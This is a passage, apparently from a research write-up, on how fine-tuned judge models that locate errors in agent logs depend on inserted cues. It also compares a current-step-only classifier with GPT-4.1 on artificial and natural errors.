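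Xu and Gao also checked whether the judges' answers followed the cue to the new last step with reasoning. The fine-tuned judges rarely chose that step and mostly picked other steps after the error, so counting only the answers that followed the cue would have missed the judges' dependence on it.

Because each log serves as its own comparison, this design avoids a problem with NLI's selected hard sets, where easy and hard items differ in more than their cues. However, all the edited logs come from one agent and one way of creating errors, and Xu and Gao can't tell whether the classifier detects traces of the misleading instruction or mistakes that are obvious from a single step.

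Results on a second benchmark, which mixes artificial errors with natural ones that agents made on their own, suggest that artificial errors are easier to recognize from wording alone. A classifier that reads only the current step tied with GPT-4.1 at 50.3% overall. It found 65.7% of the artificial errors, compared with 48.1% for GPT-4.1, but only 20.0% of the natural errors, compared with 54.5% for GPT-4.1.
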